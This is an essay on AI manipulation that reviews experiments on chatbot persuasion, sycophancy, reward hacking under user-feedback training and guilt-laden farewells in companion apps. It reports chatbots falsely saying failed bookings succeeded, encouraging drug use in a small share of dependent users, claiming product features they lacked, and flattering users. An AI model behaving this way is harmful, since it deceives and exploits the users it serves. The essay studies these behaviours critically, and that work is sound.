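Some invented figures help to separate the amount of wrong from its kind. Suppose that a sad plea changes one choice in 200. If a firm shows it to 1,000 departing customers, five of them stay who would otherwise have left. If a billion people see it, five million stay:

$$\frac{1{,}000}{200}=5 \qquad\qquad \frac{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}{200}=5{,}000{,}000.$$

Each of the five million people has the same complaint as each of the five. The larger number makes the firm's conduct far worse without adding a new kind of complaint.

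Manipulation may also wrong people whose minds it doesn't change. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 customers would have stayed without the plea, and 105 stay with it. It may be that nobody, including the customers, can tell which five stayed because of the plea. If manipulation wrongs people by changing their choices, the firm has wronged only those five. But if the wrong is in treating people as things to operate, the firm has wronged all 1,000, including the 895 who left.

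Large-scale manipulation can also give people a complaint that small-scale manipulation can't. Suppose one candidate is going to win an election with a million voters by 8,000 votes, but a chatbot's messages reach all of them and switch one voter in 200 from her to her rival. She loses 5,000 votes and he gains 5,000, so he wins by 2,000. Even people whose votes the messages didn't affect can complain, because somebody has changed who governs them. This looks like a different wrong from misleading one person about one vote.

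The owner of a popular newspaper could also sway an election with a false front-page story. The complaint against chatbots rests on the scale of their influence and the purpose of elections, and both concerns applied to propaganda long before language models existed. So the scale of influence is a reason for stricter rules on anyone who can reach that many people, and chatbots may greatly increase the number of firms and campaigns that can.

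### Who wrongs the woman when nobody meant to

When people use AI to deceive on purpose, it is easy to say who is responsible. Tarsney notes that we can prosecute scammers who generate their emails with AI just as if they had written the emails themselves. Responsibility is harder to assign in his other examples. In one, a language model invents a slander about a real person, although no human wanted to deceive anyone. In another, a political campaign has a model write an individual text message to each voter, and some of the messages are misleading without anyone on the staff knowing.

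We should ask whether someone did wrong separately from whether anyone deserves blame. A walker who misreads his map may trespass on a farmer's land without being at fault. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that young children can behave manipulatively before they are old enough to have very complicated intentions. We may blame them less, or not at all, but it would be odd to say that they can't manipulate people.

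The reductive view has an advantage here. If manipulation is wrong because it infringes a right, a firm can wrong the woman without meaning to, as the walker wrongs the farmer. If the wrong lies in the manipulator's attitude, there must be someone who has that attitude. Klenk's account of being manipulated avoids this difficulty, but someone must still be responsible for what happened.

A right also requires someone with a duty to respect it. If a branch falls on you in a storm, it hurts you without infringing any right. If a neighbour's dog bites you, the dog hasn't wronged you, but the neighbour may have, because he kept the dog and could have shut the gate. The chatbot seems more like the dog than the branch, because people made it, put it in front of the woman and can change what it does.

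Usually there are several such people. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer's model adds a sad plea to 2 in 100 farewells. A second company builds a companion app on it and tells the model to be affectionate, and the rate rises to 30 in 100. Neither company asked for sadness, and each may blame the other. But the app company could have read a sample of farewells before and after it added the instruction, and the developer could have tested what happens when customers ask for affection, since a companion app would obviously want it. If neither checked, both were careless. Their shares of the blame depend on what each could have found out and changed, and one company's carelessness doesn't excuse the other's.

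Users can also be responsible. Suppose a man asks a chatbot for a message that will get his sister to lend him money. It writes that their late mother would be ashamed of her for refusing, and he sends it after a quick glance. He didn't choose the guilt trip, but he wanted the money and didn't care how the message got it, which is the recklessness Baron describes. By contrast, the lonely woman told the chatbot about her evenings because it invited her to, and that doesn't make her partly responsible for the plea.

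Nobody is to blame if the developer and the app company both tested carefully, found nothing, and had no way to predict the first plea. One could say that the woman was unlucky rather than wronged, but the firm still has her fee. Someone who buys a stolen bicycle in good faith has done nothing blameworthy, but he should still give it back when the owner appears. Similarly, the firm should offer the woman a refund and tell her what happened. If it refuses, it does something blameworthy, even though the original message wasn't its fault.

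We could also treat the chatbot itself as the wrongdoer. Tarsney suggests that we may want to hold AI systems accountable for their behaviour if we eventually create human-level agents. Holding the companion chatbot accountable seems to add little. The firm can retrain it or switch it off without blaming it, and the woman can't get a refund from it. Blaming the chatbot would mainly help the firm, which could apologise on its behalf and continue as before.

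### Facts on which the answers depend

Much of this disagreement is moral, and no experiment could settle it. But each position also assumes something about people or machines that could turn out to be false:

- Parmer's argument from ordinary complaints assumes that people really object to manipulation as such. If they stop objecting once a case involves no lie, harm or breach of privacy, that would support Gibert. His argument from conventions assumes that players, negotiators and lawyers have in fact accepted such conventions.
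- Cohen's neutral view assumes that everyday manipulation makes people's dealings with each other easier and that honest methods couldn't easily replace it.
- The right to mental integrity covers a chatbot's messages only if they change people's minds significantly, whether in one evening or over months, and by a process that doesn't respond to reasons.
- The case for stricter standards assumes that AI systems influence more people, or influence them more strongly, than existing advertising and propaganda do. It also assumes that users won't learn to discount what chatbots write and that rival systems won't cancel each other out.
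- The worry about personal messages assumes that fitting a message to its reader makes it noticeably more effective than sending everyone the same good message.
- Blaming developers and deployers for unintended pleas assumes that affordable tests would have revealed the pleas, and that different training or instructions would have made them rarer. The claim that nobody is to blame assumes that reasonable tests would have missed them.

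## Experiments on how chatbots change minds

Suppose a man rates his agreement with a policy at 40 out of 100, talks to a chatbot for ten minutes and then rates it at 55. His ratings would be the same whether he was persuaded by a good argument or an invented statistic. Experiments like this can show whether chatbots influence people as strongly as advocates of stricter standards assume. To find out whether any of that influence is manipulation, we also need to know how the chatbot changed his rating and whether he would still accept the change if he knew how it happened.

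### How often a model uses tactics and how well they work

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, researchers at Google DeepMind separate two kinds of harm. They define manipulation by how it works on a person's reasoning, so they think it does a "process harm" even when it fails. It does an "outcome harm" only if it also changes what the person believes or does, to their disadvantage. The researchers therefore measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics ("propensity") separately from how often people change their minds or act ("efficacy"). If a firm wrongs every customer who sees its plea to stay, including those who leave anyway, only a measure of propensity would count them all.

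The researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people, covering public policy, investing and health in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants rated their view and then had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a secret aim, such as getting them to oppose a policy or put more money into a risky fund. In one version, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it no tactics and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. A comparison group turned over cards with one-sided arguments instead of chatting. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus. The charities, funds and food supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

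Another language model then searched only the replies in the public policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false promises. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked for tactics, and in 8.8% when they hadn't.

The version with tactics usually didn't change many more minds than the version without them, as it should have if the tactics did most of the persuading. On public policy, both versions did better than the cards on three of the four measures, with no reliable difference between them. On investing, the version with tactics was better at strengthening views that people already held, but no better at reversing views or getting people to stake their bonus. On health, however, only the version with tactics reversed more views than the cards did, and the version without them was worse than the cards at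 strengthening views. The health cards were unusually effective, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews from focus groups.

Some tactics may backfire. People moved less towards the model's position in conversations that contained appeals to guilt or fear, and more in those where the model disparaged some group or made them doubt their surroundings. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to guilt because the user is already resisting. The sad plea in the cancellation example is an appeal to guilt, but guilt may well work better from a companion chatbot than from an unfamiliar chatbot arguing about farm subsidies. The researchers name companionship as a setting that still needs study. Results also varied by country, with India differing from the other two in 22 of 24 comparisons.

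So a count of tactics is a poor guide to how many minds a model changes. Nor can we infer how much a model manipulates people from how many minds it changes. The researchers call their second measure "persuasive efficacy" because it includes people who changed their minds for good reasons, and a conversation may change more minds than a set of cards just by being more engaging. The count of tactics also leaves out whether the model's aim was hidden, which is central to the hidden-influence account. Participants in both versions didn't know that the model had an aim, so on that account it was manipulating them even in replies that contained none of the eight tactics.

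### Facts and apparent facts

If guilt and fear don't explain much of the persuasion, the information in the messages might. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared people's views afterwards with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. They told the models to use various strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values or giving plenty of facts and evidence. The instruction to give facts worked best, moving people 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, against 8.3 points for an instruction just to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to moral values did worse than that simple instruction.

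Giving the model information about the person added less than half a point on average. This weakens the worry about personalized messages, at least in politics. However, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* cites a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive.

Hackenburg and colleagues also counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions. This looks reassuring at first, because rational persuasion is supposed to involve giving people facts.

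Across all the experiments, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate for the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, compared with an average of 16%.

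The persuasion doesn't seem to have come from the false claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across all conditions, they found no sign that false claims increased persuasion after controlling for the total number of claims. So the falsehoods may be a by-product of making many claims. This matters for whether anyone intended to deceive, but a person who now supports a policy because of three statistics, one of them wrong, has still been misled.

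One of the training methods, which closely resembles the training case, used records of earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least twelve replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. For the open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Nothing in the procedure checked whether a reply gave anybody a good reason. On Klenk's indifference view, that should make the replies manipulative, since they were picked only because they were predicted to persuade. Yet the procedure tended to pick replies with more factual claims, most of which were presumably true. In those cases the chatbot is like the chemistry teacher who explains things clearly only because it raises marks. Anyone who doubts that the teacher manipulates his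 pupils should also doubt that the chatbot manipulates people when it tells them the truth.

Evidence from a chatbot can also correct people's mistakes. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had GPT-4 respond with evidence to people's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. In 2025, Lin and colleagues reported that chatbots persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence. These look like good examples of rational persuasion. But in 2026 Costello and other colleagues reported that language models can also convince people to believe conspiracy theories. Following what looks like evidence improves a person's view only if the evidence is good, and the chatbot's instructions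 may determine whether it is.

### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

People also persuade each other with facts, so we can ask whether chatbots do it better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with groups of people including ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, 56 elite debaters and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters had weeks to prepare, and the best could win £1,000. The experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, and the researchers did not tell these people whether they were talking to a human.

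The models moved people's views on British policies by about 13 points compared with a chat about something non-political. By the same measure, the debaters moved them by 8.3 points, the canvassers by 6.9 and the ordinary workers by 4.7. None of the 275 workers and debaters had a higher estimated effect than the models. The debaters didn't reliably do better after practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place.

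The models' main advantage seems to have been speed. They wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the models write roughly as briefly and slowly as the debaters, the models were no more persuasive than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12.

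Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why more claims persuade people more, but they can't tell from their data which is right. Each claim might add a little weight. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. Or people might treat the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. Which explanation is right matters a lot for the question of manipulation. In the first two, people are responding to reasons, as long as the claims are true. In the third, they are using a mental shortcut. That shortcut is sensible with people, because someone who can produce 37 claims about housing has usually studied housing, but much less sensible with a machine that can produce 37 claims for either side in a few minutes.

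Some of the results suggest that people didn't judge the claims well. They could hardly tell when their partner was getting things wrong. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had "lied or made things up" (the correlation was 0.05), and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. That doesn't prove manipulation, since a juror who believes a skilful liar may be reasoning well from false testimony. But we can't assume that people had good reasons for changing their minds just because factual claims persuaded them. The researchers also suggest that long, rapid messages may have given people less chance to examine the claims and think of replies.

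The models could affect behaviour as well as opinions. In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity. The model raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with a control conversation, and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions later disappeared. When the researchers contacted people again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. People forget good arguments too, so the fading doesn't show that the influence was shallow and therefore manipulative. It doesn't make the influence harmless either, because the people who gave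 money had already done so on the day of the conversation. About four and a half months later, the conversations made no detectable difference to what they gave.

### Moral judgements two weeks later

People might hold their moral judgements more firmly than their opinions about housing policy. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change the moral judgements of 53 people recruited through the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who does poor work. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. The first chatbot argued for leniency on acts the participant had rated above five and for strictness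 on acts rated below five.

Among the 26 people whom the chatbot pushed in both directions, the push towards strictness raised the average rating from 3.2 to 4.4, and the push towards leniency lowered it from 7.5 to 7.1. Two weeks later the averages were 4.7 and 7.0, while ratings of the acts in the control conversations had hardly changed. The ratings two weeks later did not differ reliably from those just after the chat, so it is safer to say that the effect lasted than to say, as Teng and colleagues do, that it strengthened.

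One weakness in the design is that the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report additional analyses that rule out this drift as an explanation. The control conversations can't rule it out on their own, because the ratings there started near the middle, at about 5.4. It would help to repeat the experiment with a chatbot that sometimes argued away from the middle.

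They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, since participants rated the two chatbots as equally likeable and convincing. That doesn't follow, because we can like someone and find him convincing while knowing that he is trying to change our minds. Supporting the hidden-influence account would require asking participants directly, with a question such as "What was the chatbot trying to get you to think?"

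In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss twenty moral dilemmas with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to follow moral rules and the other to favour whatever produces the most well-being overall. People who talked to the first version became more inclined to follow rules, and those who talked to the second became more inclined to judge by consequences. Both changes were still present when people answered the same dilemmas alone two weeks later, although the shift towards rules had weakened somewhat.

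This influence is harder to object to. If a student discusses twenty dilemmas with a tutor who is a committed utilitarian and leaves more of a utilitarian, we would normally say that she has learned something or that the tutor has convinced her. She might object if the tutor had pretended to be neutral, but that objection doesn't depend on how long her new view lasts, so we can't use a two-week follow-up to judge whether it is justified.

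### Being told that you are right

Most of these experiments used chatbots instructed to change people's minds. Chatbots can also affect people's judgement through sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them more than the facts justify. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report two experiments on its effects in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In the first, 804 people imagined being someone in a dispute whom online commenters had judged to be in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either endorsed that person's behaviour or agreed with the commenters. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had made the chatbot either sycophantic, endorsing people's actions about as often as commercial models do, or not sycophantic.

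People who discussed their own conflicts with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. In the imagined disputes, the differences were roughly 2 and 1.5 points. In both experiments, people thought the sycophantic replies were better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

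*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Science*, raised the total to three experiments and 2,405 people. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, people were no less affected when they knew a reply came from an AI or when it was written in a neutral style.

The two experiments in the earlier version compared a flattering model with a more critical one, so we don't know how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism making people more humble. Still, they offer some of the better evidence of influence that people would reject. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic model's replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or that person's point of view. A woman who asks whether she was unfair to her sister presumably wants to know how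 it looked to her sister. If the chatbot leaves that out, she may reach a conclusion that she would reject after hearing her sister's side.

These experiments also show that we can't test for manipulation by asking people straight afterwards whether they were happy with the conversation, because the people whose judgement may have suffered were happier with it.

### Showing people the tactics

If people would reject an influence once they understood it, then explaining it to them should weaken it. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested this with 488 people in the United States in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. Participants asked for advice from a chatbot built on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which had a hidden and harmful aim, such as steering someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. For about half of them, the interface warned after the third reply that the chatbot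 could be manipulative. It then labelled replies that used a manipulative tactic, and participants could open a reply to see which words were involved, how the tactic might affect them and what hidden aim it might serve.

People without these explanations moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while people with them moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Those with the explanations also thought the chatbot less ethical and less reliable, and its advice more biased.

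We can't conclude that about 12 of the 15 points were manipulation, because no group received similar warnings about a chatbot that gave good advice. If a warning makes people discount whatever a chatbot tells them, it would also have reduced the influence of sound arguments. Some people may also have guessed what the researchers were hoping for and answered accordingly. And because the interface combined a general warning with an explanation of the tactics and the hidden aim, we can't tell which of these changed people's answers.

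The chatbot's tactics were also hard to identify from its replies alone. Smith and colleagues first tried to do this, but two of the researchers agreed only moderately when they labelled 100 replies, and a language model hardly agreed with them at all. They instead had the chatbot plan each tactic before writing, and took the interface's labels from the plan. This method is harder to use to protect users of commercial chatbots, because outsiders usually can't see those chatbots' plans. The disagreement over labels is also what we would expect if Cohen is right that manipulation has no sharp boundary.

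### Paid volunteers and instructed chatbots

Most of the participants were paid volunteers who concentrated on an unfamiliar chatbot's arguments for ten or fifteen minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that it is hard to get people to do this outside a paid survey. The experiments may therefore exaggerate what a political chatbot can achieve in ordinary life. But they may also underestimate what a companion chatbot can achieve, because its user talks to it every evening, tells it her worries and has perhaps come to trust it. None of these experiments followed people through months of conversations with the same chatbot.

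Except in the work on sycophancy, the researchers gave the models an aim or a moral outlook to promote. Even the version of Gemini that was given no tactics had a secret aim. These experiments therefore resemble the instruction case, and we can learn more from them about what a firm or a campaign could do if it tried than about what chatbots do when nobody has asked them to persuade anyone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also distinguishes experimental findings from what happens outside experiments, and concludes that people do use AI for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely.

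Larger samples and longer conversations would fix some of these problems, but not the problem of the man who moved from 40 to 55, because the outcome would still be a number that both good arguments and manipulation can change.

### Asking people again

Smith and colleagues came close to a better design. After the conversation, they told everyone that the chatbot had used manipulative tactics, revealed its hidden aim, and asked them to rate its advice again. The ratings fell, even among people who had seen the warnings. But the researchers didn't ask people again about the belief itself or give them time to think it over.

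An experiment that did both could work like this:

1. Researchers ask people for their view on some question.
2. They divide the people at random into three groups. One group talks to a chatbot that uses whatever changes minds. Another talks to a chatbot that supports the same conclusion using only accurate and relevant evidence, and mentions the evidence against it. The third group doesn't talk to a chatbot.
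3. They ask everyone for their view again.
4. They tell the first two groups everything about their chatbot: its aim, its instructions, its tactics, its false claims and what it left out. They give all three groups the same full set of evidence and a week to consider it.
5. They ask for everyone's view a last time. They also ask the first two groups whether they accept the way in which the chatbot influenced them.

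The last view is a rough, practical version of the one that a person would hold in Tarsney's semi-ideal conditions. Here are some invented results:

| Group | Before | After the chat | After disclosure and a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that uses whatever works | 40 | 55 | 46 |
| Chatbot that uses only good evidence | 40 | 47 | 45 |
| No chatbot | 40 | 40 | 45 |

The third group ended at 45 without talking to a chatbot, so we can use 45 as the standard. The first chatbot left people ten points away from it, and the second left them only two points away. General distrust can't easily explain why the first group moved back so far, because the second group also learned all about its chatbot and ended at 45.

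Suppose instead that the first group had stayed at 55. Perhaps the chatbot had found a good argument that was missing from the full set of evidence, or perhaps it still influenced people even after they understood its influence. The researchers could find out by giving the third group the same argument in plain words. If that group also moved to 55, the argument was probably responsible, but if it stayed at 45, something else about the conversation was affecting the first group.

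The same approach could work for choices. A week after reading the sad plea, the woman in the cancellation example could learn where it came from and receive an offer of a full refund. If she still wanted to keep her subscription, that would be some evidence that guilt hadn't made the choice for her. If she took the refund, it would suggest that the plea had got her to do something she didn't want to do. (Researchers should test this on people who have agreed to take part and have little to lose, and not on people who really are that lonely.)

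Some manipulation would not show up in the ratings. The man with the journal gave only good advice, and his friend might still accept all of it after learning of his plan. Only the question about how he had influenced her would reveal that she objected. Her objection wouldn't prove that he had wronged her, because people sometimes resent influence they have no right to complain about, as an athlete might resent the feint that fooled him.

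## What chatbots are trained to do and what they do to users

In most of those experiments, the researchers told the chatbot what to make people believe. Companies more often train a chatbot on what people like and then release it. The training case in the cancellation example depends on the assumption that such training can produce a manipulative message nobody asked for. Researchers can test that assumption by training a chatbot this way themselves.

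### Training on approval

Developers have usually tuned chatbots using paid raters' judgments of which replies are better. Companies also have reasons to use their customers' ratings, because these cost nothing to collect, satisfied customers use a product more, and the ratings could help a chatbot suit each user. But a rating records only that somebody liked a reply. She may have liked it because it helped her, because it flattered her, or because she hadn't yet discovered that it was false. Training on ratings rewards the reply in all three cases.

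Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what such training does. They used language models in place of real users, and proceeded like this:

1. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all of their settings.
2. They had another model write thousands of opening situations, such as a user telling a chatbot therapist that he is tempted to take drugs.
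3. The chatbot replied, and a model playing the user rated the conversation.
4. They trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones.
5. They repeated this with the newly trained chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

Nobody told the chatbot to deceive or manipulate anyone, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one setting, the chatbot's booking tool failed, and the user couldn't see this. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, asking whether he wanted to visit New York in such weather. In a therapy setting, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence in users who already wanted to do these things. Harmful behaviour also increased in models from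 another family, including one more than three times as large.

It is partly fair to object that the researchers built this result into the experiment, since they created users who gave high ratings for encouragement to take drugs, and the chatbot learned to provide it. But the outcome wasn't certain, because the chatbot's safety training discouraged such replies and it could find better-rated ones only through random variation in what it wrote. The objection is weaker against their next experiment, in which almost all of the users were sensible.

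### Two users in a hundred

Williams and colleagues divided the simulated therapy users into two groups. The background information implied that users in the first group were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that those in the second made their own decisions. Only the first group rewarded the chatbot for encouraging bad behaviour. Even when this group made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their bad behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could learn this even when the background information didn't say that those users were gullible.

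Feedback from the other 98% of users doesn't protect the dependent 2% if the chatbot can tell the two groups apart. To illustrate with invented scores, suppose that each independent user gives one point for good advice and none for encouragement, and each dependent user does the opposite. Among 100 users, a chatbot that always gives good advice earns 98 points, and one that always gives encouragement earns 2. A chatbot that gives good advice to the independent users and encouragement to the dependent ones earns all 100.

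The swindler had to look for widows in the death notices, whereas here training identified the people who were easiest to influence, and a developer could use it without knowing that such people existed. This is very close to the training case. The harmful replies occurred because such replies had earned approval, which satisfies Pepp and colleagues' condition if they also tend to get around people's judgement. On Klenk's indifference view, they are manipulative even without that tendency.

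The experiment also makes it harder to decide who is to blame. A firm looks careless if affordable tests would have revealed the problem, but the standard tests revealed little here. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through public tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the training had often hardly changed the scores. It hadn't changed them at all for the chatbot that targeted 2% of therapy users. A tester who writes like an ordinary user gets ordinary advice. The firm is better placed than an outsider to find the problem, because it can search its training conversations, and in the therapy setting another language model could recognise the harmful replies in them.

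The obvious remedies had mixed results. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up to 75% of the data. The researchers also had a second model remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from learning to lie about whether bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking instead.

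That result is a practical reason not to treat manipulation as just a kind of lying. A company that checked only for false statements would have approved the second chatbot, even though it still responded to its failure by manipulating the user. A question like "Are you sure you want to go in this weather?" can't be false.

The researchers also let a therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified encouraging a harmful habit by saying that this was good for the user, and it was often willing to deceive users for their own benefit. This reasoning would suggest that the chatbot had intentions, and good ones, rather than just doing whatever training had rewarded, but Williams and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect what produces a model's answer. They had trained the chatbot without any written reasoning, so it may have learned to encourage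 harmful habits first and produced the justifications later.

### Saying yes to the customer

Training on approval could make a chatbot wrong about the facts, or it could leave the chatbot's information intact but change what it tells people. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used an imaginary shop to distinguish these possibilities. The chatbot had a table of product features, while the customer could see only the prices and wanted a particular feature, such as 5G in a phone. The table showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or had a blank entry. The researchers recorded how often Llama-3-8B said that the product had the feature, before and after training on human feedback.

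| Entry in the chatbot's table | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| Has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Blank | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The training improved the answers about products that did have the feature, but it made a "yes" a much less reliable sign that a product had it. With the three kinds of entry equally common, about 73% of the chatbot's "yes" answers before training concerned a product that the table listed as having the feature, compared with only 39% after training. When the entry was blank, the share of answers expressing uncertainty fell from 62.3% to 9.7%.

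Liang and colleagues think the chatbot didn't lose track of the truth so much as stop reporting it. To support this, they needed to measure what it "believed" separately from what it told customers. They put each matter to it as a multiple-choice question and used the probability it gave to the answer that the claim was true. They then defined a "Bullshit Index", where $r$ is the correlation between these probabilities and what the chatbot claims:

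$$\mathrm{BI}=1-|r|.$$

Suppose a chatbot gives five statements a 90% chance of being true and five others a 10% chance. If it asserts the first five and denies the rest, the correlation is 1 and the index is 0. If it does the reverse, the correlation is −1 and the index is again 0. This fits Frankfurt's view that a liar has to keep track of the truth. If the chatbot asserts the five likely statements and four of the five unlikely ones, the correlation is one third and the index is about 0.67.

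The index is undefined for a chatbot that asserts all ten, because a correlation requires some variation in what the chatbot claims. It therefore can't score a perfect flatterer, though we could reasonably assign one a score of 1. A probability in a multiple-choice test also may not be a belief. Still, the index lets us call a chatbot "indifferent to the truth" without assuming that it can care about anything, the assumption that made it difficult to call its output bullshit.

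The shop experiment has an advantage over attempts to count manipulative phrases, because researchers can check claims against the table. Liang and colleagues also had a language model look for vaguer faults, such as empty rhetoric and true but misleading statements. People who judged such examples agreed with each other only slightly more than chance would predict, although the model did better at matching the majority's verdict.

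Like the therapy experiment, the shop experiment resembles the training case, since the aim was to satisfy customers and false claims served that aim. But we don't need the concept of manipulation to explain what is wrong with selling someone a phone after falsely telling her it has 5G, because she can complain that the shop misled her. The experiment therefore supports the claim that training can produce wrongs nobody intended, but not the claim that manipulation is a separate wrong.

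### An update that flattered people

Neither experiment shows what happens when a company tunes a product that millions of people use. The best-known example is from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Among several changes, it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thought the changes together had weakened the part of the training that kept sycophancy in check. The update had done well in OpenAI's tests, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off.

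OpenAI's update to ChatGPT is a real-world example of training that appears to have made a chatbot flatter its users. It is weaker evidence about the cause than an experiment would be, because OpenAI had changed several things at once and the explanation is the company's own. It is also unclear how much of the flattery amounted to manipulation. Telling a man that his business plan is brilliant may only please him, or it may lead him to resign from his job. The randomised studies of sycophancy suggest that excessive agreement can affect what people think of their own conduct, but nobody randomly assigned users to the old and new versions of ChatGPT to measure how the update affected their lives.

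What OpenAI did next matters morally. Before the complaints, it was probably careless at worst. If it had understood why people liked the new version and kept it for that reason, it would have been more like the staff in the chance case who read the logs and leave the plea in place.

### Replies to a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues found in their audit that popular companion apps often answer a farewell with guilt or pressure. They also ran experiments to test whether this works. In one, 1,161 American adults talked to a companion chatbot called Jessie for fifteen minutes, chose a farewell message and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or carry on for up to ten minutes. In another, 1,137 people only read a farewell and a reply, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

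| Reply to the farewell | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to quit, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| The chatbot needs the user and exists only for her | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| The chatbot demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| The chatbot grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| The chatbot has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |

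All five tactics kept people chatting longer than a neutral goodbye did. The needy reply, the closest to "I'll be sad without you", had the weakest effect, and guilt did not explain that effect. Expected enjoyment mostly didn't explain why people stayed, either. Anger explained some of the extra messages, and curiosity explained why "one more thing" worked so well.

But further messages are a poor measure of whether a tactic has changed anyone's mind. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in about three quarters of them the user repeated that they were leaving. More than half of those who answered the needy reply did so politely, and about a fifth objected. One person wrote, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". A polite second goodbye may take half a minute of someone's time, but it doesn't mean they have given up their plan to leave.

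That doesn't show that the plea in the cancellation example would fail. De Freitas and colleagues point out that guilt usually depends on closeness, and their participants had talked to Jessie for only fifteen minutes, while the woman in the example has been talking to her companion for months. In a test with another 1,160 people, they found no difference between chats of five and fifteen minutes, but they tested only the curiosity tactic.

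The curiosity tactic, in which the app hints that it has one more thing to say as the user leaves, is the more troubling one. People recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, yet it made them no more likely to want to quit. In the experiment with 1,160 people, it made them more curious without making them expect any more enjoyment from staying. Whether it is manipulation depends on whether the app has something to say. If the app uses the hint because it keeps people talking, and then has to invent something, it has tricked them into expecting news.

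These experiments resemble the instruction case, because the researchers wrote the replies. The apps in the audit could belong to any of the chatbot cases. Chance is unlikely to explain all the manipulative replies, given how many there were, but a model could have learned such replies from novels without anyone rewarding it for keeping customers.

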